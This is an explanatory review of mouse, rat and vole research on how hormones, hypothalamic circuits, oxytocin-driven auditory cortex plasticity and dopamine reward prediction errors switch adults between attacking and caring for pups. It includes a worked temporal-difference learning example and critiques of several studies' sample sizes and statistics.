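Serotonin can promote or discourage pup care, depending on where neurons release it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues found in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior* that serotonin neurons projecting to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while a separate set that projects to the bed nucleus suppresses interaction with pups in virgin females.

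Mei and colleagues also searched only regions connected to the MPOA, and at least one other group of neurons promotes attacks in both sexes. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* describes these neurons, which receive input from galanin neurons. Jamieson and Kohl describe one projection from the urocortin-3 neurons that reduces investigation of pups, one that makes the mouse avoid pups, and one that causes attacks.

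### What changes in fathers

Fathers do not go through pregnancy, so something else must shift the balance from attack toward care. Li, Liu and colleagues identified one possible cause, Trpc5, an ion channel that makes neurons easier to excite. Fathers had more Trpc5 in their MPOA *Esr1* neurons than hostile virgin males did.

The team then deleted the Trpc5 gene in these neurons, which reduced the proportion containing the channel from nearly 90% to 30%. After the deletion, 53% of the fathers had significant trouble retrieving pups. Increasing Trpc5 in virgin males made them retrieve, groom and crouch over pups.

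Trpc5 makes neurons respond more strongly to the signals they already receive, but it carries no information about what a pup is. The team recorded these neurons in the same males before and after they became fathers. In hostile virgins, the neurons responded modestly as the male approached a pup and hardly at all during an attack. After the males became fathers, activity rose strongly during the approach and peaked during retrieval. Only four of the eight virgin males had attacked pups, so the comparison is based on few animals, but it fits the increase in excitability that Mei and colleagues found in mothers.

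Extra Trpc5 also changed behaviors other than parenting. Males that had it fought other males less, tried harder to escape and dived more in water. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that these behaviors may be part of a broader response that helps a father protect his young. That is possible, but the diving could also be a side effect of making a large and varied group of neurons more excitable.

Oxytocin is more important for parental care in father mice than in mothers. Miyamichi describes a 2022 study in which Inada and colleagues deleted the oxytocin gene in the paraventricular nucleus of male mice. This nucleus is one of the two main places in the hypothalamus where neurons make oxytocin. These males retrieved fewer pups and spent less time caring for them. Deleting the gene in females has little effect on care. Chemogenetically activating oxytocin neurons in virgin males made them stop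 attacking pups and start caring for them, but only if the neurons could make oxytocin.

The researchers found that individual oxytocin neurons receive more excitatory input in fathers from certain parts of the hypothalamus, including the lateral hypothalamus. Activating neurons in the lateral hypothalamus suppressed infanticide, and this effect depended on the oxytocin neurons. Researchers have not yet established whether mating, living with a female or contact with pups causes the change in wiring.

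Oxytocin may also inhibit neurons that promote attacks on pups. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes neurons in the amygdalohippocampal area, next to the amygdala, that project to the MPOA. Activating them increased infanticide in fathers and in males whose mates were still pregnant. Oxytocin reduces these neurons' activity by exciting inhibitory neurons nearby.

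Prolactin helps explain why fathers care for their young in some species but not in others. In 2020, Stagkourakis and colleagues compared laboratory mice, whose fathers care for pups, with laboratory rats, whose fathers usually don't. Male mice had more prolactin in their blood, and prolactin activates their galanin neurons. When the researchers injected rat fathers with prolactin, the rats began to care for pups.

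But a difference between species does not necessarily explain a change within one male. Li, Liu and colleagues note that prolactin does not rise when a male mouse becomes a father, although deleting its receptor from his MPOA impairs his care. The simplest interpretation is that a male mouse needs prolactin to care for pups, but something else triggers the change from attack to care.

Some virgin mandarin voles of both sexes care for pups and others kill them, so researchers can compare the two responses without comparing virgins with parents. In *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured oxytocin release in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decision-making. Release rose when caring voles approached or retrieved a pup, and fell when infanticidal voles attacked one. It did not change when the voles met an object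 similar in size and shape to a pup.

In infanticidal voles, activating oxytocin neurons that project to this region delayed attacks, while inhibiting them made the voles attack sooner. One sentence in the paper's results reports the opposite effect of activating oxytocin neurons more generally, but the abstract and that experiment's conclusion both describe less infanticide. Activating the projection also made caring males approach and retrieve pups sooner. It had no effect on caring females, perhaps because they were already quick. These results are about how soon a vole acts, so they are weaker evidence of a switch than the experiments that turned attacking mice into caring ones.

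### Hunger, stress and crowding

The review *Parenting* notes that females may neglect or attack young when food is scarce or predators threaten. The mechanism is best understood for hunger. Jamieson and Kohl explain that a group of neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus drives eating when an animal is hungry and also inhibits the MPOA by releasing the chemicals GABA and neuropeptide Y. Depriving virgin female mice of food, or artificially activating these neurons, can lead the mice to neglect or attack pups.

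The effect of hunger also depends on the female's reproductive cycle. The balance between progesterone and estradiol changes how excitable MPOA neurons are, and so how likely neuropeptide Y is to suppress them. Two equally hungry females may therefore treat the same pup differently. The presence of pups can also make hungry mice eat less.

Experience with pups can prevent the switch to attack. Virgin females that have already had repeated contact with pups do not attack them when deprived of food. In virgin female rats, a stress signal called corticotropin-releasing hormone reduced retrieval and grooming of pups when researchers put it into the brain, and high doses caused infanticide. Earlier experience with pups made the loss of care smaller and shorter, and prevented the infanticide.

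These experiments show that a pup's valence depends on the adult's past experience as well as its current hormones or hunger. They don't show what that experience changes. The females may have learned that pups are rewarding, for example, or contact with pups may have made their parenting neurons harder to suppress. Both could be true.

Living conditions also affect how males treat pups. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) links differences in male care to Agouti, a signalling protein in MPOA neurons. Group housing increased Agouti, and males with higher levels gave less care. When the researchers raised Agouti in previously tolerant males, the males gave less care and became more likely to attack pups. Agouti levels changed with long-term housing conditions but not with food or hunger, so crowding and hunger seem to affect the MPOA through different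 mechanisms.

### Why detecting a pup does not determine its valence

A virgin male must detect at least some features of a pup to attack it. After he becomes a father, the same kind of pup prompts him to care for it. A genome that specified only how to detect a pup would therefore leave the pup's valence open. It would also need to specify how the animal's state affects that valence.

The clearest support comes from the nursing females whose bed nucleus neurons researchers activated with light. The light made them attack pups instead of caring for them, though it did not alter the pups or the females' noses. Detection and valence are separable in the sense that an experimenter can change how a mouse treats a pup without changing the cues it receives.

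The brain may form a single representation of a pup and then give it a positive or negative valence, or attack and care may depend on two partly different detectors. Virgin males without vomeronasal input can still care for pups, so the cues for care must reach them by another route. Yoh Isogai, who led the experiments with silicone dummies, thinks the cues for attack and care may overlap but are not identical. If there are two detectors, fatherhood could weaken the one for attack and strengthen the one for care. The reduced vomeronasal response in fathers fits this idea.

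The switch that Mei and colleagues described could work in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers could look for neurons that combine a pup's smell with the feel of its body, then record the same cells before and after a male becomes a father. If the cells kept responding to pups the same way while his behavior changed, that would be evidence for a single representation whose valence changes.

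## How mice learn what a pup's cry means

Naive virgin mice begin to retrieve pups after a few days with a mother and her litter. The pup calls have not changed, so the virgins' brains must now respond to them differently. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from Robert Froemke's laboratory at New York University, whose experiments point to oxytocin and the left auditory cortex.

Pup calls fall between a cue that genes could specify and one that an animal has to learn. All mouse pups make similar ultrasonic calls when isolated, so selection could have favoured an innate detector for them. But the calls vary, and a female that responded only to the most typical ones would miss some pups.

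### Oxytocin and the left auditory cortex

Marlin, Mitre and colleagues used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence neurons in the auditory cortex of females that already retrieved pups reliably (*Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, 2015). Retrieval fell from 97% of trials to 49% when they silenced the left side, and from 100% to 88% when they silenced the right. The drop on the right was not significant, but they tested only five animals on that side, compared with 16 on the left, so the right cortex may still make a small contribution. Eleven of the 16 mice retrieved at least one pup with the left side silenced, which fits the finding that deaf mothers can retrieve too.

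The left auditory cortex also has a higher proportion of neurons with oxytocin receptors than the right, about 17% versus 13% in mothers and 20% versus 14% in virgins. Because virgins show the asymmetry too, caring for pups can't be the cause.

The team then tested whether oxytocin helps virgins start retrieving. They first excluded the roughly 30% of virgins that retrieved or mauled a pup without any training. The rest lived with a mother and her litter and received injections of oxytocin or salt solution. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 mice given oxytocin had retrieved at least one pup, compared with 6 of the 27 controls. Activating the oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus with light had a similar effect, and 5 of 7 mice retrieved.

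Oxytocin also helped virgins that lived alone and met pups only during the tests. After six days, 9 of 19 had retrieved pups, compared with 2 of 16 controls. They learned more slowly than those housed with a mother, so a mother's company speeds up learning but is not essential to it.

To find out where oxytocin acts, Marlin and colleagues infused it into the left auditory cortex of naive virgins. Within 12 hours, pups were retrieved by 12 of the 16 mice given oxytocin and 3 of the 11 given salt solution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about the neuroscience of drives, criticizes this comparison in *On oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*. The comparison reduces each animal's time of first retrieval to a yes or no at 12 hours, a cutoff the researchers may have picked after seeing the data. Some of the oxytocin may also have spread to other parts of the brain.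 Byrnes still thinks the effect is probably real.

### How inhibition comes to match excitation

A neuron in the cortex receives excitatory inputs, which make it more likely to fire, and inhibitory inputs, which make it less likely to. A sound usually activates both. If inhibition rises and falls in step with excitation, the neuron can fire only at brief moments, which are the same each time the sound plays. If the two are out of step, inhibition sometimes cancels excitation, and the neuron fires weakly and irregularly.

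Marlin and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the left auditory cortex of anaesthetized females. Pup calls made these neurons fire more strongly and with more precise timing in mothers and experienced virgins than in naive virgins, but all three groups responded similarly to pure tones. The excitatory and inhibitory currents that the calls produced each had about the same strength in every group, but they matched better in mothers and experienced virgins. Across different calls, the correlation between the amounts of excitation and inhibition was 0.67 in mothers, 0.62 in experienced virgins and −0.13 in naive virgins.

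Liu and Schreiner (2007) had earlier found supporting evidence in *Auditory Cortical Detection and Discrimination Correlates with Communicative Significance*. A typical pup call produced similar numbers of spikes in mothers and naive virgins, but the response in mothers generally peaked earlier and was more concentrated in time.

Oxytocin can start this change within minutes. Marlin and colleagues played pup calls to virgin mice for three to five minutes while applying oxytocin to the auditory cortex or using light to release the animal's own oxytocin. Inhibition fell within about a minute, probably because many of the cortex's inhibitory neurons carry oxytocin receptors. While inhibition was low, the excitatory inputs activated by the calls strengthened, by about 44% on average when the researchers applied oxytocin. Inhibition then recovered, and over the next hour or so its timing came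 to match the excitation's.

The neurons fired more in response to calls almost immediately, but they took about an hour to respond consistently each time a call was played. The effect was still present up to three hours after the pairing, when consistency had risen most of the way to the level in experienced females. These recordings cannot show that the change causes a mouse to retrieve pups, so the evidence for that comes mainly from the infusion experiments.

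Another laboratory has confirmed that motherhood changes the cortex's response to pup calls. Tasaka, Guenthner and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic tagging of active neurons in auditory cortex reveals maternal plasticity*, used mice in which a drug permanently labels neurons that are active within a window of several hours. Compared with silence, an hour of pup calls increased the number of labelled neurons in the auditory cortex about 1.8-fold in naive females and more than 3.6-fold in mothers. Wriggling calls, which pups make as they struggle to reach a nipple, had similar effects in naive females and mothers. Motherhood therefore doesn't increase the auditory cortex's response to every pup sound.

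The change also extends beyond the primary auditory cortex. In *The Temporal Association Cortex Plays a Key Role in Auditory-Driven Maternal Plasticity*, Tasaka, Feigin and colleagues found that a higher auditory region responds strongly to pup calls in mothers.

### How experience broadens a narrow tuning

A pup call is a string of short syllables separated by gaps. In *Innate and plastic mechanisms for maternal behaviour in auditory cortex*, Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues (2020) varied the length of these gaps. Mothers retrieved pups in response to calls with gaps of 75 to 375 milliseconds, and their auditory cortex responded similarly across that range. Virgins without pup experience were most sensitive to calls with the most common gap lengths, in both their behavior and cortical responses.

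A naive virgin's auditory cortex is therefore already biased toward typical pup calls, but its excitatory neurons respond to too narrow a range of gaps. Its inhibitory neurons are not tuned to any particular gap length. An earlier version of the paper, *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex*, attributes the excitatory neurons' narrow tuning to short-term depression, in which a synapse briefly weakens with repeated use. At the most common gaps, the inhibitory synapses apparently weaken enough for the excitatory neurons to respond.

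While virgin females lived with a mother and her litter, their excitatory neurons began to respond to a wider range of gaps. Their inhibitory neurons became more selective, which created a boundary between calls inside and outside that range, so the females had in effect learned a category of calls.

Schiavo and colleagues then tested whether that category depends on what the females hear. They sped up or slowed down recordings of pup calls beyond the normal range of timing and played them to virgins living with a litter. The virgins' behavior and neural responses adjusted to the altered calls. NYU Langone Health's *NYU Langone Study Finds Female Mice Fetch Crying Pups* gives retrieval rates of up to 75% for virgins that had learned the altered calls, but only 14% for experienced females hearing them for the first time. This is some of the best evidence that the category comes from experience,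 because a circuit that simply matured on schedule would not adapt to calls that no pup normally makes.

Mice needed both auditory cortex activity and oxytocin to learn the new timing, but the two seem to contribute differently. According to the earlier version of the paper, the cortex was needed to learn the specific features of calls, while the oxytocin system was involved more generally in learning to retrieve pups. NYU Langone Health reports that experienced females retrieved pups as little as 40% of the time when oxytocin was blocked, compared with well over 80% otherwise.

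That figure seems to conflict with Marlin and colleagues, who found no significant effect of blocking oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex of experienced retrievers. The two results would be consistent if Schiavo and colleagues blocked oxytocin while the females were still learning. The news release also overstates the finding by describing inexperienced females as instinctively hurrying to fetch crying pups. According to the paper's own summary, virgin females with no experience of pups don't recognize what the calls mean.

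It is less certain whether the initial bias is innate, since the virgins had once heard their own littermates. The earlier version of the paper uses the word "innate", while the abstract of the published version uses the more cautious "intrinsic". The question matters for the dispute over whether the cortex learns everything from scratch.

Some of what looks like learning could be an existing circuit becoming active. *Contrast Enhancement without Transient Map Expansion for Species-Specific Vocalizations* notes that naive mice may retrieve pups spontaneously in their home cage, and suggests that maternal hormones might activate a circuit already tuned to pup calls. Hormones alone can't explain how virgins learned the altered timing, but they may explain part of the change in mothers.

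*Hearing Vocalizations during First Social Experience with Pups Increase Bdnf Transcription* describes an intermediate possibility, an "open genetic program", in which genes outline a behavior and experience refines it. The study found that hearing calls during a female's first contact with pups increased the activity of *Bdnf*, a gene involved in plasticity, in her auditory cortex. An open genetic program fits Schiavo and colleagues' finding that the virgins began with a rough preference for typical calls and experience then adjusted its range.

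### What a virgin learns from living with a mother

In most of these experiments, the virgins lived with a mother as well as pups. To see what the mother contributed, Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues filmed such cages continuously for days (*Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, 2021). Virgins living with a mother and litter started retrieving pups on the second day, earlier than virgins living with pups alone.

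The mothers chased or escorted virgins back to the nest, a behavior the team called shepherding. They did this hundreds of times, but rarely when there were no pups. Virgins that mothers shepherded more often on the first day were also more likely to retrieve pups by the end of that day. This is only a correlation, and a virgin already interested in pups might have stayed nearer the nest and had more contact with the mother.

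The team also recorded from 541 neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of 17 virgins, and could identify 21 of the neurons as oxytocin neurons. Neurons there became more active when mothers shepherded the virgins or when the virgins first entered the nest. Entering an empty nest or hearing pup calls had less effect. When the team chemogenetically silenced the oxytocin neurons, virgins took longer to start retrieving, but silencing them after retrieval had begun made little difference.

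About once every two hours, mothers dropped pups and fetched them back, sometimes bringing them to the virgin. Neurons in the virgin's paraventricular nucleus responded to these retrievals although she took no part in them. Carcea and colleagues therefore tested whether virgins could learn by watching. Ten times a day for four days, a mother retrieved a pup while a virgin that did not live with her sat behind a barrier, which was clear for some virgins and opaque for others. The researchers tested each virgin about half an hour after each session.

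| Condition | Virgins that began to retrieve |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Clear barrier, virgins without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |
| Clear barrier, salt solution in left auditory cortex | 7 of 9 |
| Clear barrier, oxytocin blocker in left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |

The virgins learned about as well through a clear barrier as without one, so they did not need to touch the mother or pups during her demonstrations. They learned much less well through an opaque barrier, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, so they did need to see the mother.

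The evidence from virgins without oxytocin receptors is weaker. The difference between their 3 in 10 and the 12 in 19 normal virgins is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ 0.13). These mice also lacked the receptor all their lives and throughout the body, which could have affected them in other ways. The oxytocin-blocker experiment is more convincing because it blocked oxytocin in one brain area of normal adults and had its own control group. It also supports the infusion experiment that Byrnes criticized, since blocking oxytocin in the same place had the opposite effect.

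Seeing a mother retrieve pups may help a virgin learn to retrieve mainly by activating neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, including those that release oxytocin, while the virgin can also hear the pups. This nucleus receives signals from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes visual information. Carcea and colleagues used light to activate this connection in virgins behind the opaque barrier while the mother retrieved pups. Four of these five virgins began to retrieve, compared with one of six controls. They could not have been copying the mother's movements, because the barrier hid her from view.

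The researchers also activated oxytocin fibres in the left auditory cortex of virgins behind the opaque barrier. All four of these mice learned, but two of the four controls did too, so this experiment adds little evidence on its own.

In recordings from virgins, the auditory cortex responded more strongly to pup calls on trials when neurons in the paraventricular nucleus fired more during the mother's retrieval. This happened even before the virgins began retrieving pups themselves. In virgins that lived with a litter, the cortex's response to calls grew over several days and peaked around the time they started to retrieve. Carcea and colleagues think that repeated pairings of calls with oxytocin make the stronger response permanent. The timing supports this, though they did not track individual synapses.

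### How calls activate oxytocin neurons in mothers

In mothers, pup calls alone can activate oxytocin neurons. Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries*, played sets of 15 to 18 pup calls to awake mothers. The average firing rate of the oxytocin neurons rose from 2.9 to 5.0 spikes per second, and the increase outlasted the calls. Pure tones, adult calls and artificial sounds that shared some features with pup calls did not have this effect. In virgins, pup calls did not significantly activate oxytocin neurons, so learning depended on other events that release oxytocin while pups are calling.

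The signal reaches the oxytocin neurons through the posterior intralaminar nucleus of the thalamus, not directly from the main auditory areas. This nucleus receives auditory information mostly from the inferior colliculus, a midbrain hearing centre, and to a lesser extent from the auditory cortex. When the researchers activated fibres from this nucleus, 50 of the 67 oxytocin neurons they recorded in brain slices responded.

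These connections are too weak to make an oxytocin neuron fire by themselves. Stimulating them repeatedly, in a pattern like the one pup calls produce, weakened the oxytocin neurons' inhibitory inputs, probably because the neurons take in some of their receptors for the inhibitory chemical GABA. The neurons then fire more readily in response to their other inputs. This would explain why a mother's oxytocin neurons respond to a series of calls over tens of seconds rather than to each call.

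Chemogenetically silencing this route had a limited effect on behavior. Mothers normally approached a speaker after roughly 42 calls, and preferred the speaker when it played pup calls. With the route silenced, they showed no preference. They still retrieved pups normally in the first five trials, but less often in the next five. Silencing the route did not slow them down when they faced five scattered pups at once. The route therefore seems to help mothers keep responding to pups over time, rather than start each retrieval.

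Pup calls also led to oxytocin release in the ventral tegmental area, which contributes to motivation. Silencing the thalamic route greatly reduced this release, and blocking oxytocin receptors in the ventral tegmental area made mothers less likely to retrieve pups. Oxytocin may thus maintain mothers' motivation to retrieve pups, as well as helping the cortex learn.

It isn't clear how calls come to activate a mother's oxytocin neurons. Pregnancy, birth and nursing might strengthen the connection, or experience with calls might. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could record these neurons in virgin mice that have become expert at retrieving pups.

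### How experienced virgins differ from mothers

In the speaker test by McRae and colleagues, mothers briefly preferred recorded calls but experienced virgins did not, although they retrieve pups as well as mothers do. If that difference is real, smell may help explain it. Earlier tests of this kind often let the smell of pups into the arena, and pup odor strengthens the auditory cortex's response to calls in experienced females. An experienced virgin may therefore recognize a call as a pup's only when she can also smell a pup.

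The thalamic route offers another explanation. When Valtcheva and colleagues silenced it, mothers lost their preference for the speaker but at first still retrieved pups normally. The experienced virgins behaved similarly. Perhaps the virgins' auditory cortex has learned the calls, but the calls do not release enough oxytocin to make the sound attractive by itself. This is speculative, because the speaker test with the route silenced included only four mothers, and McRae and colleagues did not measure oxytocin release.

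The whole-brain maps also suggest that the groups process calls differently. McRae and colleagues measured how closely activity in each pair of regions was correlated across mice. Compared with no sound, pup calls increased the average correlation in naive virgins but decreased it in experienced virgins and mothers. Mothers had fewer strong correlations than naive virgins, but those correlations were stronger on average. Experienced virgins fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

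In regions that earlier research had linked to parental care, however, the experienced virgins' pattern resembled that of naive virgins more than that of mothers. This fits the experienced virgins' lack of preference for the speaker. Correlations based on so few brains are unstable, so the result needs repeating.

McRae and colleagues describe the mothers' behavior as innate and the experienced virgins' as learned, but their design can't show this. The mothers had raised two litters to weaning, while the virgins had spent only a few days with pups. Any difference between the groups could come from pregnancy and birth, or from weeks of additional practice. A fairer comparison would test mothers soon after their first birth, or virgins that had helped raise two litters.

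In the same study, neurons in the left auditory cortex were more active than those in the right even when the mice heard no calls, and this was true in all three groups. Higher activity on the left therefore doesn't show on its own that a mouse has recognized a pup, which complicates the idea that the left side specializes in pup calls. The muscimol experiment still shows that the left side matters for retrieval.

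### Whether parental care requires oxytocin

Once a female has learned to retrieve pups, she depends much less on oxytocin. Marlin and colleagues infused two different receptor blockers into the left auditory cortex of experienced females, and neither significantly reduced retrieval. Retrieval fell from 96% to 80% in eight animals with one blocker, and from 100% to 87% in three animals with the other. Oxytocin may still have a small effect, since retrieval fell with both blockers and a small effect could easily be missed with so few animals. But any such effect is much smaller than that of silencing the cortex itself.

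Females born without the oxytocin gene behave essentially normally toward pups in calm conditions, as do mice born without the oxytocin receptor and two vasopressin receptors. Under stress, however, mice born without the oxytocin receptor care for pups less.

These results do not rule out a role for oxytocin in normal learning. An animal that has never had a working oxytocin receptor may develop ways to compensate, but an adult whose receptors are suddenly blocked has no time to do so. Many laboratory mice also need little learning before they care for pups, and a test that starts with these animals can miss an effect on how quickly others learn. Marlin and colleagues excluded virgins that retrieved pups without training.

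Researchers now also doubt the long-held view that oxytocin is essential to the lasting bonds prairie voles form with their mates. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* reports that voles without the oxytocin receptor still prefer their partners after a week together. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* interprets such findings as evidence that oxytocin enhances bonding rather than directly causing it.

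These experiments concern mates rather than pups, so they don't settle whether voles need the receptor for parental care. More oxytocin signalling seems to promote care, but it could do so without being necessary for it. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, female voles with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens provided more care to unfamiliar pups.

### What oxytocin contributes to the learned cue

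Oxytocin carries no information about what a pup sounds like, so what an animal learns must depend on what it is sensing when oxytocin arrives and on which neurons respond. Being shepherded, entering the nest and watching a mother retrieve pups can all activate a virgin mouse's oxytocin neurons. Oxytocin also helps a ewe learn the smell of her lamb.

Byrnes argues that oxytocin in the auditory cortex makes mothers pay more attention to sounds in general. A mother tending a nest can't easily run away, so it may help her to notice quieter or less familiar sounds. Many of the oxytocin-sensitive neurons in the auditory cortex are inhibitory cells that connect only to their neighbours, so, as Byrnes points out, they could not signal to the hypothalamus that a pup is calling. Byrnes also cites a study in which neurons in nursing mothers were more sensitive to pure tones.

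General attention probably can't explain everything, though. Marlin and colleagues found no difference between mothers and virgins in response to tones, and Tasaka and colleagues found that motherhood increased the response to isolation calls but not to wriggling calls. A broad signal can still produce specific learning if it mainly strengthens the synapses that are active when it arrives. Oxytocin could then briefly make the cortex more responsive to many sounds but leave a lasting change only for the sounds the female hears during that time.

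A stronger response to calls also does not explain why a female fetches the pup that makes them instead of fleeing or attacking. In the nest, she hears the calls while she smells and touches pups. Smell in particular can already activate the hypothalamic circuits for care, and contact with pups is rewarding, which involves dopamine. Oxytocin can help the brain learn a call at the right time, but these other systems must connect the call to a pup and give that pup value.

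## Pup contact as a reward that trains retrieval

In experiments, something counts as a reward if an animal will work to get it or will return to a place where it was previously available. Pups meet both criteria for rat mothers. According to the review *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?*, mothers press a lever "insatiably" if it delivers pups. In their first week after giving birth, they also learn to prefer a compartment they associate with pups, but not one they associate with food.

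New mothers even preferred pups to cocaine in one kind of test. *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* describes the method, which trains rat mothers for four days, with separate daily sessions for pups and for cocaine. Mothers tested this way in the first week chose the pup compartment. The study that Jamieson and Kohl cite for the comparison with cocaine measured preferences between cues, although they describe it as lever pressing. It shows which place a mother prefers, but not how hard she would work for each reward.

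Virgin mice will also press a lever for pups, although *Wired for motherhood* cites an experiment in which nursing mice did so much more often. *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward* (Day and Shea, 2025) describes a 1973 experiment in which Van Hemel gave virgin mice a choice of two levers. One gave access to pups behind a barrier, and the other to pups the mouse could carry to her nest. The virgins consistently preferred the second, so retrieving a pup seems more rewarding than just being near one. Mice without ovaries also find pups rewarding, so the reward does not depend on ovarian hormones.

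### How an error at contact can give value to a cry

A reward can train behavior through a reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. A positive error raises the animal's expectation, and a negative error lowers it. Once the animal expects exactly the reward it gets, the error is zero and learning stops, even though the reward is as large as before.

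Temporal-difference learning, an algorithm also used in artificial intelligence, extends this idea to a series of events that ends in a reward. At each step, the error is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward received at that step, and V is the future reward the animal expects from a situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then adds αδ to V(current), where α is the learning rate.

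Suppose contact with a pup is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and a naive mouse expects no reward. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the discount factor γ be 1 and let each trial consist of a cry, an approach and contact, which ends the trial. At the first contact, the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so the value of approaching rises to 0.2. At the second, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the value rises by 0.16 to 0.36. At the third, the error is 0.64.

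The cry itself brings no reward, but it comes before the approach. On the second trial, the mouse goes from a cry worth 0 to an approach worth 0.2. This prediction error of 0.2 raises the value of the cry to 0.04.

| Trial | Error at contact | Value of approach after the trial | Value of cry after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
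| 4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

After 20 trials, contact produces almost no prediction error because the mouse fully expects it. An unexpected cry now produces a large error because the mouse goes from expecting nothing to expecting a pup. If dopamine neurons signal this error, their response should shrink at contact and grow at whatever predicts contact. The mouse can use the learned values to choose actions that lead to better situations, or the error can directly strengthen the action that came before it.

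### Dopamine activity as virgins learn to retrieve

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice*, tested whether dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area behave this way. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, then recorded from virgin females over six days of retrieval tests. Six females lived with a mother and her litter and had about 15 trials a day. Seven lived only with other virgins and had about 5 trials a day. Another three also lived apart from the litter but had about 24.

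Activity rose when a female touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. At first, the response was about as large as the response to an unexpected treat. In the two groups with more practice, the response fell sharply after the first day, and those mice soon retrieved well. In the group with only five trials a day, it stayed large and retrieval remained poorer. The decline therefore seems to depend on practice rather than on living with pups, though the group that separates the two explanations had only three mice. The mice retrieved pups faster as the response shrank, so they were not losing interest in them.

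The team also looked for learning from one trial to the next. After a trial with a large dopamine response, the mice tended to speed up their next approach, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.31 in the three groups. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because large responses occurred on trials with slow approaches, and an unusually slow approach will usually be followed by a faster one whether or not the mouse has learned anything. Random variation in speed from trial to trial would by itself produce a correlation of roughly 0.3. Shuffling the trials removed the correlation, but it would have done so whether the cause was learning or random variation.

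A second experiment, which manipulated what the mice expected, is more convincing. On each trial, a pup was either in a chamber the mouse could enter or in one it could not. One of two tones indicated which chamber probably held the pup, and then a door to the accessible chamber opened. Over several days of training, 13 mice developed a larger dopamine response to the door opening and a smaller one to the pup, as the theory predicts.

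On up to 10% of trials, the tone was misleading. Dopamine neurons responded more strongly when mice found an unexpected pup than when they found an expected one. When an expected pup was missing, activity dipped slightly after the mice had searched the chamber. Familiarity with pups can't explain these differences, because the mice were equally familiar with pups on both kinds of trial.

However, the neurons barely responded to the tones, which surprised the researchers. The mice must have learned something about the tones, because misleading ones changed the response to a pup. According to the simple algorithm, the dopamine response should have moved back to the tone, the earliest useful cue, but it moved only as far as the door. The cues were also artificial, so the experiment does not directly show value moving to a pup's cry.

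In a related rat study, *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly took litters away for an hour and then returned them. On the fifth day, half of the females did not get the pups back. This increased c-Fos in a region that inhibits dopamine neurons in mothers, but not in virgins, which had never shown maternal behavior. The result fits a negative prediction error, but each group had only five rats, and the mothers may simply have been distressed by the longer separation.

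### Silencing dopamine neurons at contact

To test whether the dopamine response causes learning, Xie and colleagues used light to silence dopamine neurons in seven virgin mice and compared them with eight controls. Each mouse had 20 trials a day for four days. On every other trial, the light came on while the mouse's snout was inside a circle 6.6 centimetres across, centred on the pup's starting position.

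The two groups performed similarly before the experiment. Once it began, the mice with silenced neurons took much longer to retrieve pups and needed more trials to reach the controls' level. Most of the delay came before they reached the pup. They were just as slow on trials without the silencing light, so the silencing seems to have changed what they learned from earlier contacts, and not just made it harder to move or pick up a pup.

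This is good evidence that dopamine at contact affects later retrieval, but it doesn't prove that learning requires the normal burst. If a drop in dopamine activity signals a negative error, silencing the neurons could have taught the mice that contact was worse than expected, rather than preventing them from learning that it was good. The mice did eventually improve, perhaps because they could learn normally on the trials without light.

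The published version, *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, concludes that contact is the primary reward and that dopamine does not directly influence the current trial. Dopamine may still affect motivation at other times. In rat mothers, temporarily inactivating the whole ventral tegmental area disrupts retrieval. Day and Shea note that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens impairs retrieval and licking but increases nursing. Dopamine therefore seems to matter more for the active parts of care than for nursing.

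### What the genome would have to specify

If contact with a pup is rewarding from the start, the genome does not need to specify the value of each cue that leads to it. Ordinary learning can give value to any recognizable cue that reliably comes before contact. Changes in the auditory cortex help a female recognize a cry, and prediction errors could then make the cry worth following. This could also explain how virgins came to retrieve pups in response to artificially slowed or sped-up calls, which no ancestor could have heard.

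The learning rule may be partly inborn. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in which Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens that send signals to dopamine neurons. The dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited after a short delay. This response roughly subtracts the previous signal from the current one, much as the formula subtracts V(current) from V(next). Dopamine neurons responded similarly in untrained mice, which suggests that the circuit can calculate this difference before the animal learns what predicts reward.

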